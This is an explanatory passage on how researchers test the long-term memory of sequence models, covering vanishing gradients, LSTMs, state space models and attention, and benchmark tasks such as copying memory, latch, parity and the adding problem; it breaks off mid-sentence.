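# Testing the Long-Term Memory of Sequence Models: Short Informative Segments in Long Sequences

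## What is long-term dependence, and why is it hard for a model to learn?

A sequence model takes an ordered series of inputs, such as the words of a text, the samples of a sound recording, the readings of an instrument, or the pixels of an image read one after another, and produces an output that may depend on any of them. Each input takes up one step. Language models are sequence models, as are systems that transcribe speech or forecast electricity demand. The nearest inputs usually matter most, but a name on the first page of a story may determine whom a pronoun on the tenth page refers to. When the correct output depends on inputs many steps back, the data contain a long-term dependence, and a model needs some form of memory to get that output right.

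Researchers mostly test for that memory with tasks built for the purpose. One such task, from *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1996), has only two sequences. The first starts with the symbol x, runs through 99 other symbols in a fixed order, and ends with x again. The second starts and ends with y and has the same 99 symbols in the middle. At every step the network has to predict the next symbol.

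The last symbol depends only on the first. The first symbol is therefore the informative segment, meaning the few steps that determine the correct answer, and the 99 symbols in the middle are filler, which carries no information about the answer. The gap, called the "time lag" in older papers, is the number of steps between the end of the informative segment and the moment of the answer. Here it is 100, from step 1 to step 101. The chance level is the score of a model that guesses among the possible answers. It is 50 percent here, since the two endings are equally common, and would be 10 percent for a task with ten equally common answers. A network that loses the first symbol immediately can still predict all the filler, because each filler symbol follows from the one before it, so it averages 99.5 percent over the whole sequence. The loss shows up only in its score on the last symbol, which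 stays at chance.

### Recurrent networks and their training

The oldest neural networks for such data are recurrent. A recurrent network keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers of fixed length, and revises it at each step. In the simple form that DiPietro, Rupprecht and colleagues (2017), in *Analyzing and Exploiting NARX Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-Term Dependencies*, take as their starting point, the update is

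$$h_t = \tanh(W_h h_{t-1} + W_x x_t + b)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, and $h_{t-1}$ is the previous hidden state. Training adjusts the weights $W_h$ and $W_x$ and the offset $b$. The tanh function squeezes each result into the range from −1 to 1. The weights are the same at every step, and the output depends only on the current hidden state. Any information about step 1 that the network retains at step 100 must therefore be stored in $h_{100}$.

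Training needs a measure of error, $E$, and its gradient: how much, and in which direction, the error would change if each weight changed a little. The training procedure then moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the error. The usual way to get the gradient of a recurrent network is backpropagation through time. One imagines a separate copy of the network for each step, so that a sequence of 100 steps becomes a network 100 layers deep, and works backwards from the error through all the copies. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, write the result as a sum with one term for each earlier step $k$:

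$$\frac{\partial E_t}{\partial \theta} = \sum_{k \le t} \frac{\partial E_t}{\partial h_t}\,\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_k}\,\frac{\partial^{+} h_k}{\partial \theta}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, and the last factor is their immediate effect on the state at step $k$. The middle factor carries the error from step $t$ back to step $k$. In the task with x and y, the network can learn to store the first symbol only through the term for the first step. If that term is negligible, the network gets almost no training signal for storing the symbol.

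### The vanishing gradient

It usually is negligible. A change in the state at step $k$ reaches step $t$ only by passing through every state in between, so the middle factor is itself a product of $t-k$ factors, one per step:

$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_k} = \prod_{i=k+1}^{t} \frac{\partial h_i}{\partial h_{i-1}}$$

If no factor is larger than some number $\eta$ below 1, the product is at most $\eta^{\,t-k}$, which falls exponentially as the gap grows. This is called the vanishing gradient problem. If the factors stay above 1, the product may explode instead. Over long gaps, small differences in the factor change the product by a very large amount. The last column below uses 784 steps, a common length in these tests and the number of pixels in a 28 by 28 image of a handwritten digit.

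| Factor per step | Left after 10 steps | Left after 100 steps | Left after 784 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.00003 | less than 10⁻³⁵ |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.0004 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| 1.01 | 1.10 | 2.7 | about 2,400 |

Raising the factor from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the surviving signal about 1,200-fold. At 0.99, a network can learn practically nothing from the start of the image during training, while at 0.999 it receives nearly half of the original signal.

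The factors are usually below 1. Each one is a recurrent weight multiplied by the slope of the squeezing function, and the slope of tanh reaches 1 only at zero. If a single unit has a recurrent weight of exactly 1 and the input to its tanh stays at 0.1, the slope is 0.99, which puts the unit in the second row of the table. The logistic sigmoid, which early networks often used instead of tanh, is much worse because its slope never exceeds 0.25. In the network that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber trained for comparison on the x and y task, a single recurrent unit with a logistic sigmoid had to carry the first symbol, and its weight started between −0.2 and 0.2. Its factor was therefore at most 0.05 at the start of training, which leaves at most about one part in ten trillion of the gradient after ten steps. Consistent with this, a method based on the same kind of gradient solved the task in up to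 78 percent of runs with a gap of 4, but no run with a gap of 10 succeeded within five million training sequences.

Taking larger training steps does not make up for a small gradient. As Hochreiter and Schmidhuber pointed out, a higher learning rate enlarges the contributions of recent and distant steps by the same factor, so the sum over $k$ still consists almost entirely of its recent terms. The network keeps improving at whatever it can predict from nearby inputs, which in the example is all of the filler, and its total error falls while the dependence on the first symbol stays unlearned. Exploding gradients are easier to handle, since one can rescale a gradient that has grown too large.

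A 1994 argument, restated by El Hihi and Bengio in *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-Term Dependencies*, shows that a simple recurrent network cannot store information reliably and also keep every factor at 1. To hold a fact while noisy inputs keep arriving, the state must sit near an attractor, a configuration to which it returns after a small disturbance. Disturbances must therefore shrink from step to step, which means the factors are below 1. The training signal passes backwards through the same factors, so when the network stores something robustly, the gradient for learning to store it vanishes. Salvador-Pomarol, Montanari and colleagues (2026), in *Learning infinite context windows in recurrent architectures via spatial neural computing*, show that even when the starting weights put the factors at exactly 1, the inputs and the squeezing function push a standard network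 off that value.

### Three ways of carrying information forward

Gated networks give the information a path of its own. The long short-term memory, or LSTM, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced, adds to the hidden state a memory cell $c_t$. In their first version the cell simply added new content to its old content, so the factor along this path was exactly 1 and the error signal travelled back unchanged. Around the cell they placed gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at each step. An input gate decides how much new content enters, and so protects the cell from filler; an output gate decides when the rest of the network may read the cell. Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins (2000), in *Learning to Forget*, found that this design broke down on continual versions of the benchmark problems and added a third gate, the forget gate $f_t$, which lets the cell empty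 itself. The cell of the now standard LSTM follows

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t$$

where $i_t$ is the input gate, $\tilde{c}_t$ is the candidate for new content, and $\odot$ means multiplication number by number. The factor from one cell value to the next along this path is just the forget gate, so the table above applies to it directly: a gate that stays at 0.999 keeps 46 percent of the stored value over 784 steps, and a gate at 0.99 keeps practically none. The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, is a simpler network built on the same idea. Gates make factors near 1 possible without guaranteeing them. When DiPietro and colleagues measured the gradient early in training on 784-step images with shuffled pixels, the LSTM, like the simple recurrent network, received essentially no learning signal from steps far from the end.

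State space models keep a recurrent state but drop the squeezing function from its update, which becomes linear: $h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t$. The factor per step is then the matrix $A$, whatever the input, and a designer can choose it. In the common form $A$ is diagonal, so each component of the state decays at its own fixed rate. *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences* (Orvieto, Smith and colleagues, 2023) describes how S4, the model that made the family prominent, sets these rates by treating the inputs as samples of a continuous signal, taken at intervals of $\Delta$. With one usual choice of starting values, each component shrinks by a factor of $e^{-\Delta/2}$ per step. A component then loses half its content in 14 steps if $\Delta$ is 0.1, and in almost 1,400 steps if $\Delta$ is 0.001.

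On two tasks of the Long Range Arena, a benchmark of long sequences, Orvieto and colleagues found that ordinary recurrent layers did no better than random guessing, with or without the squeezing function. The same kind of network matched the state space models on every task once they made the recurrence diagonal, controlled its initial decay rates and normalised the state. Later models such as Mamba let the recurrence matrix $A$ vary with the input, so that what the network keeps depends on what it reads. Goomba Lab's *On the Tradeoffs of SSMs and Transformers* relates this to the gates of the LSTM.

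Transformers, the design behind most large language models, abandon the chain of states altogether. Their central operation is attention, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, define by

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

In attention, every step produces three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The current step compares its query with the keys of all earlier steps by taking dot products and dividing them by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of a key. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values. One operation connects the current step to any earlier step, whether it is 5 or 5,000 positions back. In a recurrent layer, the longest path grows in proportion to the length of the sequence. Attention avoids the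 long product of factors between distant positions, which is the main cause of the vanishing gradient.

A Transformer must store the keys and values of every step it may need to consult, and the work of comparing all steps with each other grows with the square of the sequence length. *State Space Attention* (2026) reports that, among small models of about 20 million parameters, two recurrent designs hold a constant 6.11 MiB of state, while a comparable Transformer holds 24 MiB after 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 240 MiB after 10,240. Transformers therefore work within a context window, a maximum number of steps, and have no access to anything that has dropped out of it.

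### Compressing the past or searching it

A memory test thus puts a different demand on each kind of model. *Priming* (2026) describes the stored keys and values as an exact memory and the state of a state space model as a fading one. A recurrent model has to select what to write into a fixed-size state as each input arrives, usually before the question appears. Kempner Institute's *Repeat After Me* explains that such models fall behind Transformers at copying text because of a limit that applies to any model with fixed-size memory. To repeat 1,000 random letters, for example, a model must hold about 4,700 bits, so a state of any fixed size will be too small once the text is long enough.

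A short informative segment takes little memory to store, with one bit enough for x or y and a little over three bits enough for one digit out of ten. When a recurrent model fails to recall such a segment, lack of capacity is therefore rarely the reason. More likely causes are that the stored item decayed, that filler overwrote it, or that training never taught the model to store it. Salvador-Pomarol and colleagues similarly distinguish how much a state can hold from how long an input influences it. *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* proves that state space models have a strong bias towards recent inputs and shows in experiments that this bias impairs the recall of distant ones.

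Attention can still access the informative segment if the window is long enough, but it has difficulty picking that segment out. Suppose one informative step is hidden among 783 steps of filler. If all the scores are equal, the informative step receives 1/784 of the weight, about 0.13 percent, and the filler dominates the average. To receive half the weight, its score must exceed that of the filler by the natural logarithm of 783, or about 6.7. Doubling the filler raises this requirement by only 0.7, so length alone makes the task only slightly harder. A distractor, a filler input that resembles the informative one, does more harm, because a single distractor with the same score takes as much weight as the informative step.

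Theory supports this division of labour. *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz, 2026) studies prediction problems in which a model has to combine pieces of its history. When a piece's position determines where it belongs, state space models learn as fast as attention with strictly less memory. When the model must find the piece by its content, a state space model with input-dependent decay needs an exponentially larger state to match attention. The paper's experiments with full Transformers and Mamba-2 agree with these results.

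Researchers disagree about how much of the practical difference comes from such limits. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025) accepts that the limits exist but attributes the poor scores of state space models mainly to training that fails to find a good solution. The two families are also less distinct than they were, because many recent language models combine state space and attention layers. Goomba Lab puts the best ratio at roughly three to ten state space layers for each attention layer. A hybrid can pass a memory test using either kind of layer, and its score alone does not show which kind it used.

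## Why hide a short informative segment in a long sequence?

The task with x and y follows a template that most memory tests share. A sequence of fixed length N contains an informative segment of k steps, where k is much smaller than N. Filler takes up nearly all the rest. An input near the end, the cue, signals that the model should answer. In the x and y task, k is 1, and the last filler symbol acts as the cue because it always comes just before the answer. *Complex Evolution Recurrent Neural Networks (ceRNNs)* (2019) calls these parts the target sequence, filler and trigger.

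To answer correctly, a model must recognise the segment as the part that matters, store it, protect it from later input, and release it only when the cue appears. These tasks can conflict. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber considered a single memory unit with one incoming weight. That weight must let the informative input into the unit but keep the filler out, so training pushes it in opposite directions at different steps. The outgoing weight has a similar conflict, since it must pass the content on at the cue but keep it from disturbing correct outputs at all other times. Both conflicts get worse as the gap grows, because there is more filler to keep out and there are more correct outputs to protect. The LSTM uses gates to separate these tasks.

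If the designer doubles the filler, the segment is as easy to recognise as before and takes no more memory to store, but the model has to hold it for longer and against more inputs. A score that falls as the filler grows therefore tracks how well the model carries a fixed amount of information across a gap. *Streaming Recurrent Memory* (2026) uses the template in this way. It presents five to eight symbols, then 0, 100, 200 or 500 waiting steps, then a cue and the queries, with the same 480 examples at every delay. The recurrent units are untrained, and a linear readout tests what their state still contains. The condition with no waiting steps is the control, because a unit that fails there has some problem other than holding on to the symbols.

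The design also lets the tester control the minimal gap, the shortest gap anywhere in the training or test data. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber insisted that it be long. Many earlier recurrent networks had learned from very short sequences and then generalised to very long ones. This shows that a rule can carry over to longer inputs, but it doesn't show whether the network could have learned the rule across a long gap.

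### Dense tasks

In a dense task, by contrast, every step carries a little of the evidence. The usual example is classifying an image whose pixels arrive one at a time. Lengthening the sequence adds evidence, detail to combine and steps to remember at the same time, so a change in the score has several possible causes.

Recent inputs alone may also be enough for a good score. DiPietro and colleagues trained a large LSTM to recognise handwritten digits from 784 pixels in a fixed shuffled order. It got 7.6 percent of the test images wrong, where guessing would get 90 percent wrong. When they repeated the experiment with only the last 200 pixels of each image, the error was 7.4 percent, a difference within the normal variation between runs. The first 584 pixels had given the LSTM no measurable benefit, so its 7.6 percent error was not evidence that it used them. The error of their own network,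 which has direct connections to distant earlier states, rose from 4.5 to 6.0 percent without the early pixels, so it had been using them.

When a long stretch of filler follows a short informative segment, recent inputs give no information about the correct output, and one can calculate exactly what a model without memory would score.

### The copying memory task

The best-known task built on the template is copying memory. It goes back to the experiments of Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, and Arjovsky, Shah and Bengio (2015), in *Unitary Evolution Recurrent Neural Networks*, gave it the form that most later work follows. The letter T here stands for the delay, and the whole sequence has T + 20 steps. The first ten inputs are random symbols from an alphabet of eight. Then come T − 1 blanks and one delimiter, which is the cue, and finally ten more blanks, during which the model has to answer.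 The correct output is a blank for the first T + 10 steps, followed by the ten symbols in their original order. With digits as the symbols, a dash for the blank, a colon for the delimiter and T = 20, one example looks like this:

```
Input:   5027316604-------------------:----------
Output:  ------------------------------5027316604
```

The model must output each symbol exactly T + 10 steps after reading it. The eight possible symbols are easy to recognize because they occur nowhere else in the input. Each symbol carries 3 bits, so the ten-symbol segment carries 30 bits, whether T is 100 or 2,000. A state of fixed size can therefore hold the segment at any delay, unlike the ever longer text in the Kempner Institute's argument.

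The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy. At each step the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct output, and the score is the average over all steps. The memoryless baseline is the best score available to a model that stores nothing about the segment. Such a model can still output blanks with complete confidence for the first T + 10 steps, at a loss of zero. At each of the last ten steps the best it can do is to give all eight symbols a probability of 1/8, at a loss of ln 8, or about 2.08. Averaged over the sequence, this gives

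$$\frac{(T+10)\cdot 0 + 10\cdot \ln 8}{T+20} = \frac{10 \ln 8}{T+20}$$

| Delay T | Memoryless baseline (mean loss) | Share of all outputs that a memoryless model gets right |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.173 | 92.7% |
| 500 | 0.040 | 98.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.020 | 99.1% |
| 2,000 | 0.010 | 99.6% |

The baseline loss shrinks as the delay grows, even though a memoryless model guesses one in eight of the symbols correctly on average at every delay. A model with a mean loss of 0.02 has learned most of the task at T = 100 but nothing about the symbols at T = 1,000. Loss curves for this task are therefore hard to interpret without the baseline on the same plot.

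There are two ways to keep the baseline the same at every delay. One is to average only over the ten answer steps, which gives a baseline of 2.08; the survey *State-Space Modeling in Long Sequence Processing* (2024) reports it in this form. DiPietro and colleagues instead lengthened the segment in proportion to the delay, from 5 symbols at a delay of 50 to 40 symbols at a delay of 400, so that a model that always outputs blanks has the same error rate at every delay. But their symbols came from an alphabet of ten, so the amount to store also rose with the delay, from about 17 bits to about 133. When their LSTM failed at the longer delays, either change could have been responsible.

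### How models have scored on it

Arjovsky and colleagues compared several recurrent networks of about 6,500 parameters each at delays of 100, 200, 300 and 500. Their own design was a unitary network, whose recurrent matrix preserves the length of the state vector and so neither shrinks nor enlarges the signal from step to step. The LSTM beat the memoryless baseline only at a delay of 100. At the longer delays its loss settled almost exactly on the baseline, so it had learned when to output blanks and when to start guessing, but nothing about which symbols to output. The unitary network solved all four delays after relatively little training, and its loss never plateaued at the baseline.

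In the same paper, the LSTM classified handwritten digits, a dense input of 784 pixels in their natural order, with 98.2 percent accuracy, against 95.1 percent for the unitary network. This LSTM was larger than the one in the copying experiment and had over six times as many parameters as the unitary network, so the comparison is not quite fair. Still, an LSTM did better than the unitary network on a sequence of 784 steps, although the LSTM in the copying experiment could not carry ten symbols across 200.

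The LSTM failed because it was hard to train. In *Recurrent Orthogonal Networks and Long-Memory Tasks*, Henaff, Szlam and LeCun (2016) trained an LSTM with 80 units on the copying task. It too had difficulty getting below the baseline, but it eventually converged to the solution. An LSTM can evidently hold the 30 bits, but gradient descent takes a long time to find the weights for it.

Henaff and colleagues also worked out by hand how a linear recurrent network can solve the task, and their construction explains why unitary networks solve it so easily. The network's state consists of many pairs of numbers. At every step the network rotates each pair by its own fixed angle, chosen so that all pairs return to their starting positions together after T + 10 steps. Each symbol enters as a random pattern across the pairs, which is effectively noise to the output layer while the pairs are out of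 step. Each pattern returns to its original form exactly T + 10 steps after it entered, so the output layer can read the symbols one at a time, in order, while the others remain scrambled. One more number in the state acts as a switch that keeps the output blank until the delimiter arrives. The blank input symbol has no connection to the rotating pairs, so the filler cannot disturb them.

A random orthogonal matrix, the real-valued equivalent of a unitary one, is close to this construction. A network initialized with one solved the task almost immediately, while a network initialized with the identity matrix never did. However, the construction requires the delay to be the same every time, and *Mamba* (2023), which introduced the state space model of that name, points out that a linear model can solve fixed-delay copying just by keeping track of time.

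Later papers tested unitary and orthogonal networks on longer delays. *Tunable Efficient Unitary Neural Networks (EUNN) and their application to RNNs* (2016) reports success at 1,000 steps, where the LSTM again failed. *Complex Unitary Recurrent Neural Networks using Scaled Cayley Transform* (2018) tested delays of 2,000 steps with networks of about 22,000 parameters each, and its own design was the first to approach zero loss. In *Cheap Orthogonal Constraints in Neural Networks* (2019), only ExpRNN, the network introduced in that paper, converged fully to the correct answer at 2,000 steps.

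Later networks have not always bridged longer delays. In *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Dobson and Ragni (2026) tested an orthogonal network that came close to a perfect score at a delay of 100 but then fell back to the baseline. At a delay of 250, it never beat the baseline. Earlier orthogonal networks had bridged far longer delays, so the cause is probably a detail of this network, such as its activation function or training. The paper's alternative, a network that shifts its whole content down by one slot at every step, solved both delays. But its state holds eight numbers for every step of the sequence, so it has room for every input, including blanks, and never has to select what to keep.

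Researchers also use the task to compare training methods on a single network. *Learning Long-Range Dependencies with Temporal Predictive Coding* (2026) found differences between methods with a delay of only ten steps in a sequence of 40. The standard form of temporal predictive coding, a substitute for backpropagation through time, failed. Adding a term that carries each weight's influence forward from step to step allowed it to match backpropagation.

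Copying remains a standard check for new designs. *CogScale* (Bendi-Ouis, de Coudenhove and Hinaut, 2026), a set of small synthetic tests, includes a version with a silent delay and a trigger. It reports the best of 150 training runs for each kind of model, none larger than about 100,000 parameters. The Transformers made no errors at either of two difficulty levels. The LSTM's error rose from 57 percent at the easier level to 84 percent at the harder one, while Mamba's fell from 42 to 13 percent. The harder level has longer segments, longer delays, a larger alphabet and more training examples. *CogScale* attributes Mamba's improvement to the extra examples. Because all four things change together, readers cannot tell from the scores how much the longer delay affected any of the models.

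*Dynamical Memory Transformer* (Bendi-Ouis and Hinaut, 2026) tests models on selective copying, in which the model must reproduce ten marked symbols scattered among irrelevant ones. The number of marked symbols stays at ten however long the sequence is. Each model was trained on sequences of length 256 and then tested, without further training, at lengths up to 262,144. Mamba and the paper's own recurrent hybrid kept their median error per symbol below 1 percent up to length 1,024, four times the training length, but both eventually failed on longer sequences. The Transformer had a window of 277 tokens, and its median error was already 78 percent at length 512 because many of the marked symbols had dropped out of the window. Such a test comes close to measuring a model's memory span, the longest gap over which it still answers reliably.

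### Blank, predictable and random filler

In the copying task, all the filler before the delimiter is the same blank symbol, so a network only has to learn to ignore one input. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber tried filler that is harder to ignore.

Their Task 2a is the x and y task, with its fixed run of 99 symbols. The LSTM solved it in all 18 runs, after 5,040 training sequences on average. The next best model, the neural sequence chunker, solved it in 33 percent of its runs, after 32,400 sequences on average. The chunker is a pair of recurrent networks. The lower network learns to predict the next input, and the upper one processes only the inputs that the lower one failed to predict. Once the lower network has learned the fixed order, the upper network no longer receives the filler, and the first and last symbols become adjacent in its input. The chunker succeeded by shortening the gap, so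 predictable filler can make a model's memory look longer than it is.

Task 2b replaces the fixed run with 99 random draws from the same 99 symbols and leaves the x or y at each end as before. The chunker's lower network can no longer predict any of the middle symbols, so none are removed from the sequence, and the chunker failed. The LSTM still succeeded in every run, after 5,680 sequences on average, about 13 percent more than with the fixed order. Each random symbol carries about 6.6 bits, so the network receives some 650 useless bits while it holds a single useful one. Random inputs around a short segment therefore test how well a network protects stored information in a way that blanks do not.

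Task 2c is harder still. Each sequence begins with a start symbol, then x or y, then at least q random filler symbols. After that, the cue has a one in ten chance of appearing at each step, and once it appears the network must identify whether the second symbol was x or y. During training, the network receives an error signal only at the end of the sequence. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber varied q and the number of different filler symbols, and averaged 20 runs for each setting.

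| Minimum number of filler steps (q) | Different filler symbols | Times each one occurs, on average | Weights in the network | Training sequences the LSTM needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | about 1 | 364 | 30,000 |
| 100 | 100 | about 1 | 664 | 31,000 |
| 200 | 200 | about 1 | 1,264 | 33,000 |
| 500 | 500 | about 1 | 3,064 | 38,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | about 1 | 6,064 | 49,000 |
| 1,000 | 500 | about 2 | 3,064 | 49,000 |
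| 1,000 | 200 | about 5 | 1,264 | 75,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | about 10 | 664 | 135,000 |
| 1,000 | 50 | about 20 | 364 | 203,000 |

These counts are not comparable with those for Tasks 2a and 2b, where the learning rate was a hundred times higher and the network received an error signal at every step. Within the table, a gap 20 times as long requires only about 1.6 times as much training, as long as the number of different symbols grows with the gap. At a fixed 1,000 steps, cutting the number of different symbols from 1,000 to 50 makes training take four times as long, even though the network still has to remember only one bit and has far fewer weights to adjust.

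Every symbol has its own input line, and so its own weights into the memory cells and gates. The slowdown must therefore have a cause other than the network confusing the random "distractor symbols" with x or y, and Hochreiter and Schmidhuber attribute it to oscillating weights. When the network gives a wrong answer, training adjusts the weights of the symbols that appeared in the sequence. A symbol that appeared once contributes one small change to its weights, while a symbol that appeared 20 times contributes 20, mostly in the same direction. In the next sequence, the altered weights of the frequent symbol act on the memory cell about 20 times. If that sequence calls for the opposite answer, the correction may well go the other way. The weights of frequent symbols swing back and forth, and until they settle, these symbols keep disturbing the cell that should be holding x or y.

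## Which early memory tasks turned out to be too easy?

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber made their tasks so demanding because they had found that randomly guessing a network's weights could solve several memory benchmarks of the early 1990s within a few hundred attempts, without any learning.

### Latch, two-sequence and parity

Three of these benchmarks go back to Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), who also argued in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult* that robust storage makes the gradient vanish. They wanted the simplest task that requires a network to store something for a long time. The first few values of each sequence determine which of two classes it belongs to, and the rest are Gaussian noise. The network outputs the class at the last step.

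The latch problem reduces this task to the storage of one bit. The network is a single recurrent unit,

$$a_t = w\,\tanh(a_{t-1}) + h_t$$

where $h_t$ is the input at step $t$ and $w$ is the recurrent weight. The opening inputs are adjustable numbers, with separate values for each class, and training tunes them along with $w$. They stand in for the output of another network that has already recognised the class. If a training method cannot find good values when it is free to set them directly, it cannot train another network to produce them either. The final output should be 0.8 for one class and −0.8 for the other. When $w$ is greater than 1, the unit has two stable states, one positive and one negative. A strong opening input pushes it into one of them, and weak noise leaves it there. Backpropagation through time could find this solution on short sequences but failed more and more often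 as they grew longer.

In the two-sequence problem, the network must also recognise the class from the first N values, which follow one of two patterns. Noise fills the rest of the sequence. The parity problem has no filler. The input is a series of 1s and −1s, and the network must report whether the number of 1s is odd. This takes only one bit of memory, but every 1 flips the answer, so a network that loses its running result at any point does no better than chance.

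Bengio and Frasconi, in *Credit Assignment through Time*, compared training methods on the last two problems. On parity, gradient methods quickly got much worse as sequences grew longer. The pseudo-Newton method, a form of backpropagation that adapts the step size for each weight, misclassified 3 percent of sequences when the maximum length was 3 and 41 percent when it was 10.

### Solving the tasks by guessing

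In *Evaluating Benchmark Problems by Random Guessing* (1999), Schmidhuber, Hochreiter and Bengio tried to solve the same tasks by guessing the weights. They drew every weight at random between −100 and 100 and ran the network on 100 training sequences, 50 from each class, each 500 to 600 steps long. If every final output was within 0.1 of its target, they tested the network on 100 new sequences. Otherwise they drew all the weights again. The networks that passed classified at least 99 percent of the new sequences correctly.

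| Task | Guesses needed, on average | Training sequences needed by earlier methods |
|---|---|---|
| Latch, adjustable opening inputs | 6 | 1,600 |
| Latch, opening input fixed at 1 or −1 | 22 | no figure |
| Two-sequence, N = 1 | 718 | no figure |
| Two-sequence, N = 3 | about 68,000 | 6,400, with 6% errors remaining; 2,900 with a later method |
| Parity | 250 to 2,906, depending on the network | 810,000 at 25–50 steps; 3,400 at 250–500 steps, with 12% errors remaining |
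| Parity with noisy inputs | 41,400 | similar to parity without noise |

Each guess is a complete set of weights, and the experimenter can discard it at its first wrong answer, so testing a guess takes roughly as much work as training on one sequence.

On the two-sequence problem, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's earlier paper, *LSTM Can Solve Hard Long Time Lag Problems*, compared 718 guesses with the 6,400 sequences of the best 1994 method, while noting that the 1994 paper did not define N. The 1999 study, which Bengio co-authored with them, gives N = 3 for the 6,400. At N = 3, guessing was about ten times slower than the 1994 method. Guessing won clearly on the latch problem and on parity without noise, but lost on noisy parity and on the harder N = 3 version of the two-sequence problem.

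The latch problem is easy to solve by guessing because nearly any weight $w$ between 3 and 100 works. The noise has a variance of 0.2, so its standard deviation is about 0.45. With $w = 3$ the unit settles near 3 or −3, and a single noise value would have to be more than six standard deviations from zero to flip it. The two opening inputs also need little more than the right signs. The three parameters have only eight combinations of signs, so a handful of guesses should be enough.

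When N = 3, the guessed weights must also separate two arbitrary patterns of three numbers, which depends on the weights' relative sizes. Adding noise to the parity inputs likewise requires more exact weights, and in the same small network it raised the number of guesses from 2,906 to 41,400.

### Why a guessable task is a weak benchmark

Solutions are dense in weight space when a sizeable share of all possible weight settings solve the task. An average of 718 guesses implies that roughly one setting in 718 is a solution. A training method can find one by trying enough different settings, without tracing an error back to the input that caused it. Of the six methods that Bengio and colleagues tried on the two-sequence problem, the best was a random search that tries points around the best solution so far and keeps only improvements. A good score on the task is therefore weak evidence that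 a method can learn long-term dependences in a network with thousands of weights, where random search would fail.

The starting range of the weights also affected the comparison and accounts for some of the latch problem's apparent difficulty. Bengio and colleagues started every parameter between −0.5 and 0.5, but the latch requires $w$ above 1, so none of their networks could store a bit at first. Guessing $w$ between −100 and 100 gives a suitable value almost half the time. Schmidhuber and colleagues warn that the results of guessing, like those of other methods, depend on this interval.

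The networks with guessed weights carry a bit across more than 500 steps of noise, so these tasks can still show that a particular network retains information. They are poor evidence, however, that a training procedure is good at teaching a network to do so. The share of weight settings that solve a task also varies with the network, so a task that is trivial for a unit with three parameters may be a fair test for a much larger one. Schmidhuber and colleagues therefore recommend guessing as a routine first check on a benchmark, with the network specified.

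### Two requirements for a better task

To the long minimal gap, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber added a second requirement: random guessing must not solve the task quickly.

Short examples make learning much easier, as Bengio and colleagues had also noticed. On the latch and parity problems, a network that first trains on short sequences soon reaches the right region of weight space and can then handle long ones. To limit this effect, they drew sequence lengths between T/2 and T rather than between 1 and T.

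Other benchmarks of the time, such as the embedded Reber grammar, were less strict. This grammar generates strings of letters by a random walk through a diagram. The network has to predict each next letter, and to predict the second-to-last one it must remember the second. In the shortest strings, the gap between them is only about nine steps. An older method, recurrent cascade-correlation, solved the task in half of its runs, and real-time recurrent learning also succeeded in some. The LSTM failed in only two of 150 runs. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber used the task because older methods did not fail on it completely, and they judged that those methods could hardly have solved it if the minimal gap had been slightly longer.

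Hochreiter and Schmidhuber met the second requirement with tasks that need either many weights or very exact ones. In the x and y task, guessed weights would have to make all 99 filler symbols harmless at once. Their modified two-sequence problem is also hard to solve by guessing, though the network still has to store only one bit. The targets are 0.2 and 0.8 with random noise added, and the network has to learn the average target for each class to within about 0.015. With N = 3 and sequences of at least 100 steps, the LSTM needed about 270,000 training sequences, roughly ten times as many as it needed to classify every test sequence correctly in the ordinary version.

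### The adding problem

The adding problem requires a network to remember values precisely. Each step supplies a marker and a random value between −1 and 1. The marker is 1 at two steps, −1 at the first and last steps, and 0 everywhere else. At the end, the network must output the sum of the two values marked 1. The other values come from the same range, so only the markers distinguish the informative steps from the distractors that fill the rest of the sequence.

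Hochreiter and Schmidhuber drew each sequence's length at random between T and 1.1T. They placed one marker at random among the first ten steps and the other among the first T/2 − 1 steps still unmarked, so both values come at least T/2 steps before the answer. If the first marker fell on the first step, they treated its value as zero. They scaled the sum to the range from 0 to 1 and counted an output as correct if it was within 0.04 of the target. A network that always outputs 0.5 would be correct about 15 percent of the time.

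Their LSTM had only 93 weights. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Minimal length T | Minimal gap | Training sequences needed | Errors on 2,560 test sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 74,000 | 1 |
| 500 | 250 | 209,000 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 853,000 | 1 |

At T = 1,000, individual runs needed between 370,000 and 2,020,000 training sequences. A gap ten times as long required about 11.5 times as much training, whereas in Task 2c a gap 20 times as long required only 1.6 times as much. One probable reason is that a small drift in the memory cell corrupts a stored real number but not a stored bit.

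The adding problem may favour the LSTM, because its cell adds new content to old. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber therefore also tried a multiplication problem, where the target is the product of values between 0 and 1. At T = 100, the LSTM needed 482,000 sequences to get the error rate on recent sequences below 7 percent, and 1,273,000 to get it below 0.65 percent.

Later work mostly uses a simpler form of the adding problem. The values lie between 0 and 1, one marker falls at random in each half of the sequence, the target is the plain sum, and the score is the mean squared error. The best a model can do without memory is to output the average sum, which is 1. Its error is then the variance of the sum. A value drawn evenly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, so

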